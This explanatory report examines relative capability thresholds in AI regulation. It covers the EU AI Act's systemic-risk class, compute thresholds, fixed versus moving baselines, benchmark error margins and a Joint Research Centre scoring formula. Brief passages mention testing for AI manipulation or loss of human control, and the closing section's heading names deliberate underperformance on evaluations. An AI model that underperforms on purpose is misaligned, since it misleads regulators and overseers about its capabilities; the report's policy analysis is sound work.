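# Judging AI systems against earlier systems and against people: relative benchmarks as capability thresholds

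## What it means to judge an AI system against earlier systems or against people

A relative threshold for AI is a level of ability that a rule defines by comparison, such as as capable as the most advanced models, no more capable than a model already in use, better than the tools of some past year, or as good as a skilled person. Laws, company safety policies and commercial contracts all contain such thresholds. A developer whose model meets one may have to notify a regulator, run further tests or add safeguards. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT) that have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced such models. The idea is older than AI. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative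 to Competitors*, point to a principle of European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

A comparison can put an AI system in a legal class, and it can help a regulator or a company decide how closely to oversee that system. Whether the comparison is good enough for either purpose depends on what it measures and how much reasoning is needed to get from the measurement to the decision.

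### From a score to a duty

The measurement usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly scores 70%. That score affects law or policy only after someone infers a capability from it, estimates the risk from that capability and attaches a duty to the risk.

Going from a test score to a claim about capability is already a substantial inference. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A rule about what a model can do needs at least generalized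 accuracy, and probably more, since answering exam questions well is different from doing a job well. Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. A low score may reflect a weak model or too little effort by the tester. Technical guidance helps more with running tests than with interpreting them. For example, NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network for AI measurement, explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

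Risk is distinct from capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define it as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Capability affects both, because a model that helps chemists find new medicines might also help a terrorist find new toxins. But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are, whether they can get access to it and how well prepared society is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that company policies often fail to specify the user, even though a model with a given benchmark score may be able to automate an attack for an expert but be of little use to a beginner.

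The last step is deciding what duties a risk creates. This is a choice about what to tolerate, which no measurement can settle. Someone has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how much expense a safeguard is worth and which way to err when the estimates are poor.

A rule-maker can draw the line at more than one point along this route. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries: in US aviation the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. A capability threshold states instead a level of ability at which a rule or policy demands something, such as notification, testing or safeguards. It stands one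 step further from the harm. (Thresholds for training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, stand further off still, and Koessler and colleagues would use them only as a first filter.)

Risk thresholds are better in principle, since the rule is meant to limit harm, but nobody can estimate the risk reliably. AI has produced few incidents from which to calculate rates, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgment, and a company that must stay under a limit has a motive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. In practice, developers have adopted capability thresholds more readily than risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include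 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reported in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds were the most common type in company frameworks.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they are tied to a capability instead of a concrete scenario of harm. Capability thresholds can be too strict or too lenient. A threshold based on the mere possibility of harm may be too strict if the people who would do the harm have no access to the model. Thresholds for hacking and persuasion may also look equally demanding but correspond to quite different risks.

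### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold sets a level or outcome that does not depend on how any other system or person performs. The aviation figure is one, and so is the Frontier Model Forum's example of a capability threshold, a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A relative threshold needs something to compare the system with, and it can concern risk as well as capability. A relative measure of risk is usually called marginal risk, meaning the risk a system adds to what is already possible with other available systems and tools.

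An AI system may be compared with another model, called here the reference model. This might be the developer's own previous release, a competitor's product or whichever model currently leads the field. The system may also be compared with a group of people, whose measured performance on the same tasks under stated conditions is a human baseline. Some measures use people's working time as a scale. A model's time horizon, for example, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Finally, the system may be compared with the tools people had at some past date, such as the search engines and textbooks of 2021. The natural measure is then uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use all of these references,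 with no shared baseline across companies, so two firms that both report a "small marginal risk" may be reporting different things.

Rule-makers still have good reasons to favour comparisons. No one can yet say at what score, on which benchmark, a model becomes dangerous. Williams and colleagues explain that absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and have little evidence about them, but that two systems can still be ranked when the absolute probabilities are unknown. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about ordinary business software in *MARIA*. They consider an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system but has no reliable record of the right answers, perhaps because outcomes arrive years later or are too expensive to collect. Measuring the difference between the old process and the new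 one is then more practical than computing the risk of either.

Miller (2024) observes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a model's benchmark score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. But any flaw in the reference carries over to the ranking. If the old process was unsafe, for example, a new one that is slightly better may be unsafe too.

### Fixed and moving references

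A reference can be fixed, like the tools of 2021, or it can change as the field does. Deleting one word can turn a fixed reference into a moving one. Koessler and colleagues note that the British government defined frontier AI in 2023 by comparison with "today's most advanced models", and that a later definition, otherwise identical, dropped "today's".

A model can drop out of a category without changing if the category is defined against a moving reference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best results on a wide range of general benchmarks. A system that qualifies this spring may no longer qualify two years later, even though it is just as capable and perhaps more widely used. The number of systems that such a time-based definition covers also depends on how fast the field moves.

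The choice matters most when improvement comes in small steps. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with old tools, each of five successive models raises their success rate by 4 percentage points, and a policy requires new safeguards when a model raises it by 5 points.

| Tools available | Novices who succeed | Rise over predecessor | Rise over old tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tools only | 5% | – | – |
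| First model | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second model | 13% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third model | 17% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth model | 21% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth model | 25% | 4 points | 20 points |

The second model crosses the threshold when compared with the fixed reference, although no model crosses it when compared with its predecessor. By the fifth release, novices succeed five times as often as they did at the start, but a company that compared each model with the one before it would have recorded five acceptable increases.

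Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) describes this pattern as a danger of post-AI baselines, which count the riskiest models already available as part of the background. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum also gives the opposing argument that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others release similar models with weaker safeguards. In the example, if the fourth model is freely available, withholding the fifth keeps novices at 21% and does not return them to 5%. This is a fair point about the effect of a single release, but it does not show whether 21% was acceptable, and a policy that uses only the moving reference does not address that question.

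A rule's effect also depends on whether it measures the increase in percentage points or as a percentage of the earlier figure. A gain of four percentage points is an 80% increase from 5% but a 19% increase from 21%. A rule set at a 50% increase over the predecessor would catch the first model and none of the others. For a similar reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute amounts, since a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

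### What makes a comparison fair

Both sides of a comparison must be tested on the same tasks. Developers revise benchmarks, drop faulty questions and report results on subsets, so two percentages reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. The tasks must also still distinguish between the competitors. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them, and two models that both score 99% may then differ a great deal on harder work.

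Effort and tools must be comparable. A person given an hour, a search engine and a cash prize sets a different baseline from a volunteer given ten minutes, which is one reason Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, ask researchers to report more fully how they obtain human scores. For a model, the conditions to match include the harness, which is the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and feeds it the task. Changing the harness alone can change a score substantially.

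Elicitation must be adequate on both sides of the comparison, but developers can have an incentive to make it uneven. A developer who wants to show that a new model is no more capable than an old one gains from testing the new model weakly and the old one thoroughly. A developer who wants to market the new model as more capable has the opposite incentive.

Finally, a comparison needs an error margin. The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those the tester might have asked, and another sample would have given another score. Miller sets out the standard formula for questions marked right or wrong. For a score of 70% on 200 questions:

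Standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

95% interval = 70% ± 1.96 × 3.2 points = about 64% to 76%

The margin of error on the difference between two models is wider, since both scores are uncertain. If each model scores near 70% and the tester treats the results as independent, the margin is about 9 points either way. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which narrows the margin because models tend to find the same questions hard. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, it shrinks to a little over 6 points, so a 6-point lead on such a test is still not quite distinguishable from chance. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,000 questions. These figures also assume that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct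 standard error was three times the one calculated under that assumption.

Uncertainty this large affects rules differently. If a duty begins only when a model demonstrably exceeds its reference, a small and noisy test favours the developer, because it will rarely show that the model does so. A finding of "no significant difference" can mean that the models are equal or that the test was too short. A rule that relies on similarity must therefore specify how large a difference is acceptable and require a test that can detect one of that size.

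Comparisons with people are usually less precise than comparisons with earlier systems. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions and five human participants, placed one model at the 98th percentile of human scores, with a 95% interval from 86 to 100, and another at the 53rd percentile, with an interval from 0 to 91. The second interval includes the possibility that the model was worse than all five participants. Uplift trials have the same problem on a larger scale. In the five-model example, a trial would need more than 300 novices in each group to distinguish the first model's 4-point gain from zero, and about 5,000 in each group to distinguish it from the 5-point threshold.

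### Classification and oversight

Classifying a system means deciding which set of rules applies to it. The decision is mostly yes or no, must come out the same whoever makes it, and often comes before anyone has studied the system in detail. A relative result suits this well enough. If the class is "models at the frontier", a model's rank on an agreed benchmark is close to what the class means. Ziosi and colleagues treat such categories as heuristics that speed up later decisions, and warn that firms may game the definitions to escape the category with heavier rules.

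Overseers have to decide how much testing and what security a system needs, who may use it, and whether to release it at all. These decisions depend more on the size and nature of the possible harm than on the system's place in a ranking. The Frontier Model Forum describes company frameworks that have two separate steps. The developer first checks whether a model has crossed a threshold for a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it has, the developer then assesses whether it can acceptably deploy the model or train it further, given the model's safeguards and planned setting.

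The second and fifth models in the example above are in the same class because they fall on the same side of the fixed threshold, although 13% of novices succeed with one and 25% with the other. Under a rule that covered only the most capable model available, the second model would have entered the class when it was released and left it when the third appeared, even though novices using it kept succeeding at the same rate.

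## The EU AI Act: a legal class defined by the most advanced models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Whether a model belongs to this class depends mainly on how it compares with the best models of the day, so the standard changes as those models improve. Companies that provide any general-purpose model in the EU must normally document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model has systemic risk, they must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

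### How a model enters the class

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Article 3(65) uses that term to define systemic risk. A systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

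Under Article 51(1), a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a trained model), the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

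The Act does not name a benchmark on which a model must match the leaders. Instead, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the usual approximation:

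Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text a model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from this formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%, which matters only for models very close to the threshold.

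Compute is a crude measure of ability, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that it is the best available metric for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that its model will cross it. The provider may learn this before training begins, when there is no model to benchmark.

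In Recital 111, the Act's legislators call the number an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement with benchmarks. Article 51(3) lets the Commission do this through delegated acts, secondary rules it adopts under powers the legislators granted.

There is little sign that it has used this power. The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, lists seven milestones and no change to the compute threshold, although a list of application dates might omit such a change.

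### Contesting the classification

Under Article 52(2), a provider can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally does not belong in the class. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the procedure. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. In May 2026, the Commission's website offered only the original version, from July 2025.

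A provider can try to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones despite its training compute. The Commission expects this argument to include actual or forecast benchmark results. A forecast might extrapolate from the scores of smaller models, since the final model may not exist yet. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else about the model that is relevant to its capabilities, such as its architecture, its training data and techniques, and the tools it is likely to use.

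The burden of proof is on the provider. Its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider both how far the model exceeds the compute threshold and how it scores. The provider's duties continue unless and until the Commission accepts its arguments. If the facts then change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

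Because the provider has to prove that its model does not match the most advanced models, uncertain test results leave the model in the class, whereas they would usually keep it out. The guidelines are much less definite about how to make the comparison. They specify no benchmarks, no reference models and no margin by which a model must trail the leaders, so a provider could choose the tests on which its model looks weakest.

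A provider may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. It explains that such a model still poses risks that the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. Safeguards count towards that duty but do not exempt the provider from it.

The rule is sensible for a classification, because without it a company could escape the obligations to test and maintain its safeguards just by promising good ones. But the rule also puts heavily protected and unprotected models in the same class, so the class is a poor guide to how much danger remains after mitigation.

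### How many models, and for how long?

In paragraph 38 of the guidelines, the Commission expects the "most advanced" level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve, and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". It does not specify how many models qualify, and the wording of the Act supports several answers. The narrowest reading requires a model to equal the single best one, while a broader reading requires only that it belong to a leading group, in which case someone must decide where the group ends.

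Even the narrow reading covers more models than it seems to, because benchmarks are imprecise. On a test of 200 questions, a model that scores 6 points below the leader may well match it, given the margin of error. One model may also lead in programming and another in biology, and the definition does not specify whether a model has to match the leaders in everything, in most things or in one. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This is workable, but they take into account how many models a regulator can assess when choosing the range, and nothing in the definition requires that range.

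As with any moving reference, an unchanged model should in principle leave the class when enough others overtake it, but the procedure makes leaving harder. A model's training compute never falls, so a model that crosses the 10^25 threshold stays above it unless the Commission raises the threshold. A provider whose model entered by Commission decision can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The guidelines describe no similar request for a model that entered through the compute presumption, since its provider makes its case when it notifies the Commission.

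The Commission will judge whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, so it can treat two equally capable models differently. For example, one company might notify the Commission of a model in January, when it equals the best in the world. Another might notify it of an equally capable model in December, after several rivals have pulled ahead. Only the second company would have a good argument for staying out of the class, and only because it notified the Commission later.

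The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, without mentioning risk, and then defines systemic risk as the risk specific to those capabilities. The definition is therefore not strictly circular, though it can look that way because a model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The two terms are not synonyms either, since a provider can in principle show that its model has the capabilities but not the risk.

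The main difficulty is the word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk. Suppose only three models can find serious flaws in widely used software without help this year, and thirty can next year. The danger to the public has probably grown, because many more people have access to such a model. But the ability no longer distinguishes the most advanced models, so on a literal reading the risk is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities and therefore no longer systemic. The text alone does not rule out this result, though a court might avoid it by reading the definition in light of its purpose.

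A moving standard still has a serious defence. Regulators can examine only so many models, and new kinds of danger should appear first in the most capable ones. Just before the Commission gained its power to fine providers in August 2026, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a civil-society group, urged regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Erben and colleagues also suggest that a once-risky model might stop being risky because newer AI systems help defend against it, or because people have built up resilience to the harm.

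The objection is that a rival's improvement doesn't guarantee any of this and leaves the older model as dangerous as it was. The newer model might help defenders, but it might equally help attackers, and a ranking doesn't show which it will do. Adaptation is a good reason to relax the rules for an old model once someone has checked that the adaptation has happened.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, contains a better argument for letting models leave the class. It compares frontier models with chemicals under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which treats a substance as new until it appears on an official list. A model would likewise leave the frontier category once regulators understood its abilities and risks. This is a good reason to let the class's membership change, but a model would leave because of what regilators had learned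 about it, and its rank would be at most a rough substitute for that knowledge.

### A fixed line or one that follows the largest model

The compute presumption fits poorly with the definition it serves, because 10^25 is a fixed number and the most advanced models keep changing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed thresholds like this. They also considered a threshold that rises with the largest model trained so far, such as one covering any model that a company trains in the next three months using at least a tenth of that model's compute.

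Their forecast starts from the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and run the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median for each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

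| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The fixed thresholds capture a growing number of models, while the relative threshold captures about 15 each year. Comparing 165 with 15 overstates the difference, because the first figure counts every model up to the end of 2028 and the second counts only that year's releases. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median gives roughly 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, about three times as many as the relative threshold would capture. The running total matters more to a regulator who must supervise old models as well as new ones.

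The forecast is much more reliable about the direction of the trend than about any particular number. It relies on a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The database omits many lesser-known models, so the medians are probably too low, but some of the models counted will never reach the EU market. Kumar and Manning found that their intervals contained all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their forecasting model to data from those same years. Somewhat better evidence is that their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 was close to Epoch's count of 24. Erben and colleagues, also using Epoch's data, produced a far wider range, from 25 to 2,007 models above the threshold between August 2025 and August 2026.

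A relative threshold would also remove models from the class quickly. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, today's largest model would fall outside the tenfold band in 17 to 20 months, although people may still be using it then. One unusually large training run could push several other models below the threshold at once.

Erben and colleagues add that companies would find it hard to plan for such a threshold, and that the leading developers might time their disclosures to influence it. They prefer to raise the fixed threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year.

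A review would have to settle the purpose of the compute threshold. To cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, a regulator must keep lowering the threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less and less compute. But the most advanced models use more compute each year, so a regulator who wants to cover only those must keep raising it. Erben and colleagues identify this choice as an open question about the Act's purpose. Paragraph 38 points towards covering only the most advanced models, but the duties that follow from classification concern harm, which depends on what a model can do.

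### Fixed lines in American law

The two main American state laws on frontier models do not compare a model with the most advanced ones. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in 2025, covers a model if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. The version the legislature first passed also required a training cost above $100 million, but lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. Under either law, a company can tell whether its model is covered without knowing about its competitors, and the model stays covered however far the field advances.

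California had earlier considered comparing models with a fixed standard instead. At one stage, SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a model that used 10^26 operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, smaller and smaller training runs would have met that standard, so the law would have covered more and more models. The final bill dropped the comparison and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have narrowed its coverage as computing became cheaper.

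The case for definitions that officials can update rests partly on the history of American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, the government had to raise it repeatedly, and the measure eventually became useless. Compute thresholds for AI could fail in the same way, and they are more vulnerable because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

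Updating the legal definition of a frontier model is hard in the United States. To change a rule, a federal agency must usually publish a proposal and respond to comments, which can take from several months to several years. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision also ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress would therefore need to state clearly that an agency may redefine a frontier model, and by what measures. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act explicitly gives the Commission this kind of power. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

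### Adding a test for danger

Moving or raising the threshold would not help with a model that is dangerous without being especially advanced. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes classifying models by their harmful tendencies as well as their general abilities, arguing that a model behind the frontier may still help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

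Under this proposal, every general-purpose model would first take a fairly cheap set of capability tests. A companion study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* offers a method for scoring them. Testers would also look for early signs of manipulation or loss of human control. Models that passed a minimum level of capability, or were intended for sensitive settings such as medicine, would then take more expensive tests for specific dangers, including help with biological weapons and hacking. An expert group would set the minimum and revise it.

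The level of the minimum matters most in this design. If it is close to the frontier, a weaker model with dangerous knowledge of biology, the kind the proposal is meant to catch, might never undergo the biological tests. A low minimum would require expensive testing for many more models. Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature, particularly for manipulation and loss of control.

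The proposal would also have to be adapted to the Act. A model behind the frontier could enter the class only if the Commission decided that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A safety benchmark could also conflict with the rule that safeguards do not count, because many such benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and refusing is a safeguard. If a good score could take a model out of the class, a provider could remove its model by training it to refuse, even though someone might later bypass or remove that training. Regulators could avoid this by using safety benchmarks only to bring models into the class, or by testing models with their safeguards switched off.

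## Scoring models on one scale: the Joint Research Centre's proposal and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The EU AI Act requires judging whether a model matches the most advanced ones, but a model has many abilities, and different benchmarks rank models differently. A regulator therefore needs a way to combine several results into one comparison. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a method developed for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The paper is an external study that does not represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether regulators should use the method to classify models under Article 51.

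Epoch AI maintains a more elaborate scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch built the index to track progress, but it addresses a problem that any legal scale will face, since benchmarks soon become too easy and someone has to replace them.

### The basket of tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions with ten possible answers each. GPQA Diamond contains science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in a mathematics collection, and HumanEval consists of short programming exercises. The other two test longer work with tools. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix faults in real software, and in MLE-bench it must do machine-learning engineering. These two are expensive to run, so the proposal uses only part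 of each, for example 50 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks.

The Commission's guidelines let providers choose their own tests, so a provider could pick the ones on which its model looks weakest. A fixed basket would prevent this. As a rough guide, a test run should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. Companies can test their own models only if the questions are public, but public questions can leak into training data, so the study suggests that a regulator might also keep some test sets hidden.

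Hobbhahn and colleagues tried out the method by running 33 models on the first four benchmarks. Their worked example therefore does not measure how well a model carries out long tasks with tools.

### From four scores to one

They combine the scores by principal component analysis, which represents each model as a point on a graph with four axes, one for each benchmark, and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so this direction runs roughly from the weakest models to the strongest, and the researchers interpret a model's position along it as its general capability. Before the analysis, they subtract each benchmark's average and divide by its spread, so that no benchmark dominates merely because its scores vary more.

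Let P stand for a model's result on MMLU-Pro, G for GPQA Diamond, M for MATH level 5 and H for HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The total is then:

Score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25

The four benchmarks count almost equally, at between 23% and 26% each, once scores are adjusted for spread. GPQA has the largest multiplier because models' scores on it vary least. Ten extra percentage points on GPQA add 0.33 to the total, and ten on HumanEval add 0.20.

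This single score explains 69% of the variance in the four sets of results. The rest reflects differences in what models are good at, which the score does not show. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly the same score (1.78 and 1.83), although DeepSeek-V3 is about 10 points better at mathematics and Claude is about 5 points better at programming.

The threshold is the score of a reference model. The study uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, and describes this choice as arbitrary. It suggests that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. It leaves the actual choice to the enforcement authority, which would base it on legal, policy and risk considerations.

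Most models are so far from the frontier that running every test on them would waste money, so the proposal screens them in three steps. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The rest must then score at least 40% on GPQA and 45% on MATH. Only models that meet these minimums take the other tests and receive a total score. All these percentages are illustrative. The MMLU-Pro test alone would remove 19 of the 33 models.

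| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.792 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.827 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 |
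| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 |

For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives:

(2.60 × 0.763) + (3.27 × 0.551) + (2.30 × 0.662) + (1.98 × 0.884) − 5.25 = 1.81

For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives:

(2.60 × 0.732) + (3.27 × 0.359) + (2.30 × 0.452) + (1.98 × 0.829) − 5.25 = 0.51

DeepSeek-V3 passes the threshold and Llama fails. Llama might not even reach the final step. It just clears the MATH minimum but misses the GPQA minimum, and the proposal does not make clear whether a model is excluded for missing one or only for missing both.

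Both results differ slightly from the table because the published formula uses rounded multipliers. The difference matters at the threshold. The rounded formula gives GPT-4o only 0.98, so a company that relied on it would conclude that the reference model falls short of its own score. A legal version of the formula would have to specify the multipliers more precisely.

Ranking the same two models by training compute reverses their order. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, which by the usual approximation means about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the Act's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold. Of the two, the compute presumption would therefore cover only Llama, while the benchmark score would cover only DeepSeek-V3.

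The Act defines the class by capabilities, so the benchmark score is more direct evidence than the compute figure when the two conflict. The compute figure has the advantage of not depending on how well anyone ran a test.

### Close cases

Mistral Large falls 0.051 short of GPT-4o. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.27 / 198 = 0.0165 to the total, and about three more correct answers would close the gap. For a model that gets 44% of the questions right, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, or about seven questions. The gap that decides Mistral Large's legal status is therefore less than half the standard error on just one of the four tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues would average three runs of GPQA, which reduces the variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

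They tested how robust the ranking is by adding random noise to the scores and by removing benchmarks or models. They compared the new rankings with the original using Kendall's tau, a statistic that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Removing any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, so at most 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. With only two benchmarks left, the values were between 0.80 and 0.88. Even when they calculated the weights from just three models, the average tau was 0.81. They call the tests preliminary but conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes.

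That conclusion is too strong for a classification. The 33 models range from Llama 2 (2023) to o3-mini (2025), and most pairs are so far apart that almost any sensible measure would order them correctly. A legal class depends on the few models near the threshold. If HumanEval is dropped from the formula and the other multipliers stay the same, Mistral Large overtakes GPT-4o and enters the class. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves thought that HumanEval might already be saturated by May 2025, so a regulator would probably soon retire the benchmark that keeps Mistral Large out.

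The choice of reference matters far more than any of this. Principal component analysis can rank the models, but the reference determines how many of them count as "the most advanced". Nine of the 33 models are in the class if the reference is GPT-4o, but only two are if it is o1-preview.

A regulator could avoid drawing the line where models are crowded together. If the reference were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six models would qualify, and the next model scores 0.44 lower, more than eight times the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Fewer classifications would then depend on a few questions, at least until new models filled the gap.

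### Failed runs and deliberate underperformance

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest reasoning models available in early 2025, yet it came 31st out of 33 because, according to the study, it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The three-step screening would have eliminated it at the first step, with 49.9% on MMLU-Pro. Other rows of the table also look wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 8% on MMLU-Pro but 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than o1-preview. The study filled in a few missing scores statistically, and this may be one of them. It presents the table as a proof of concept and warns that there may be more such cases.

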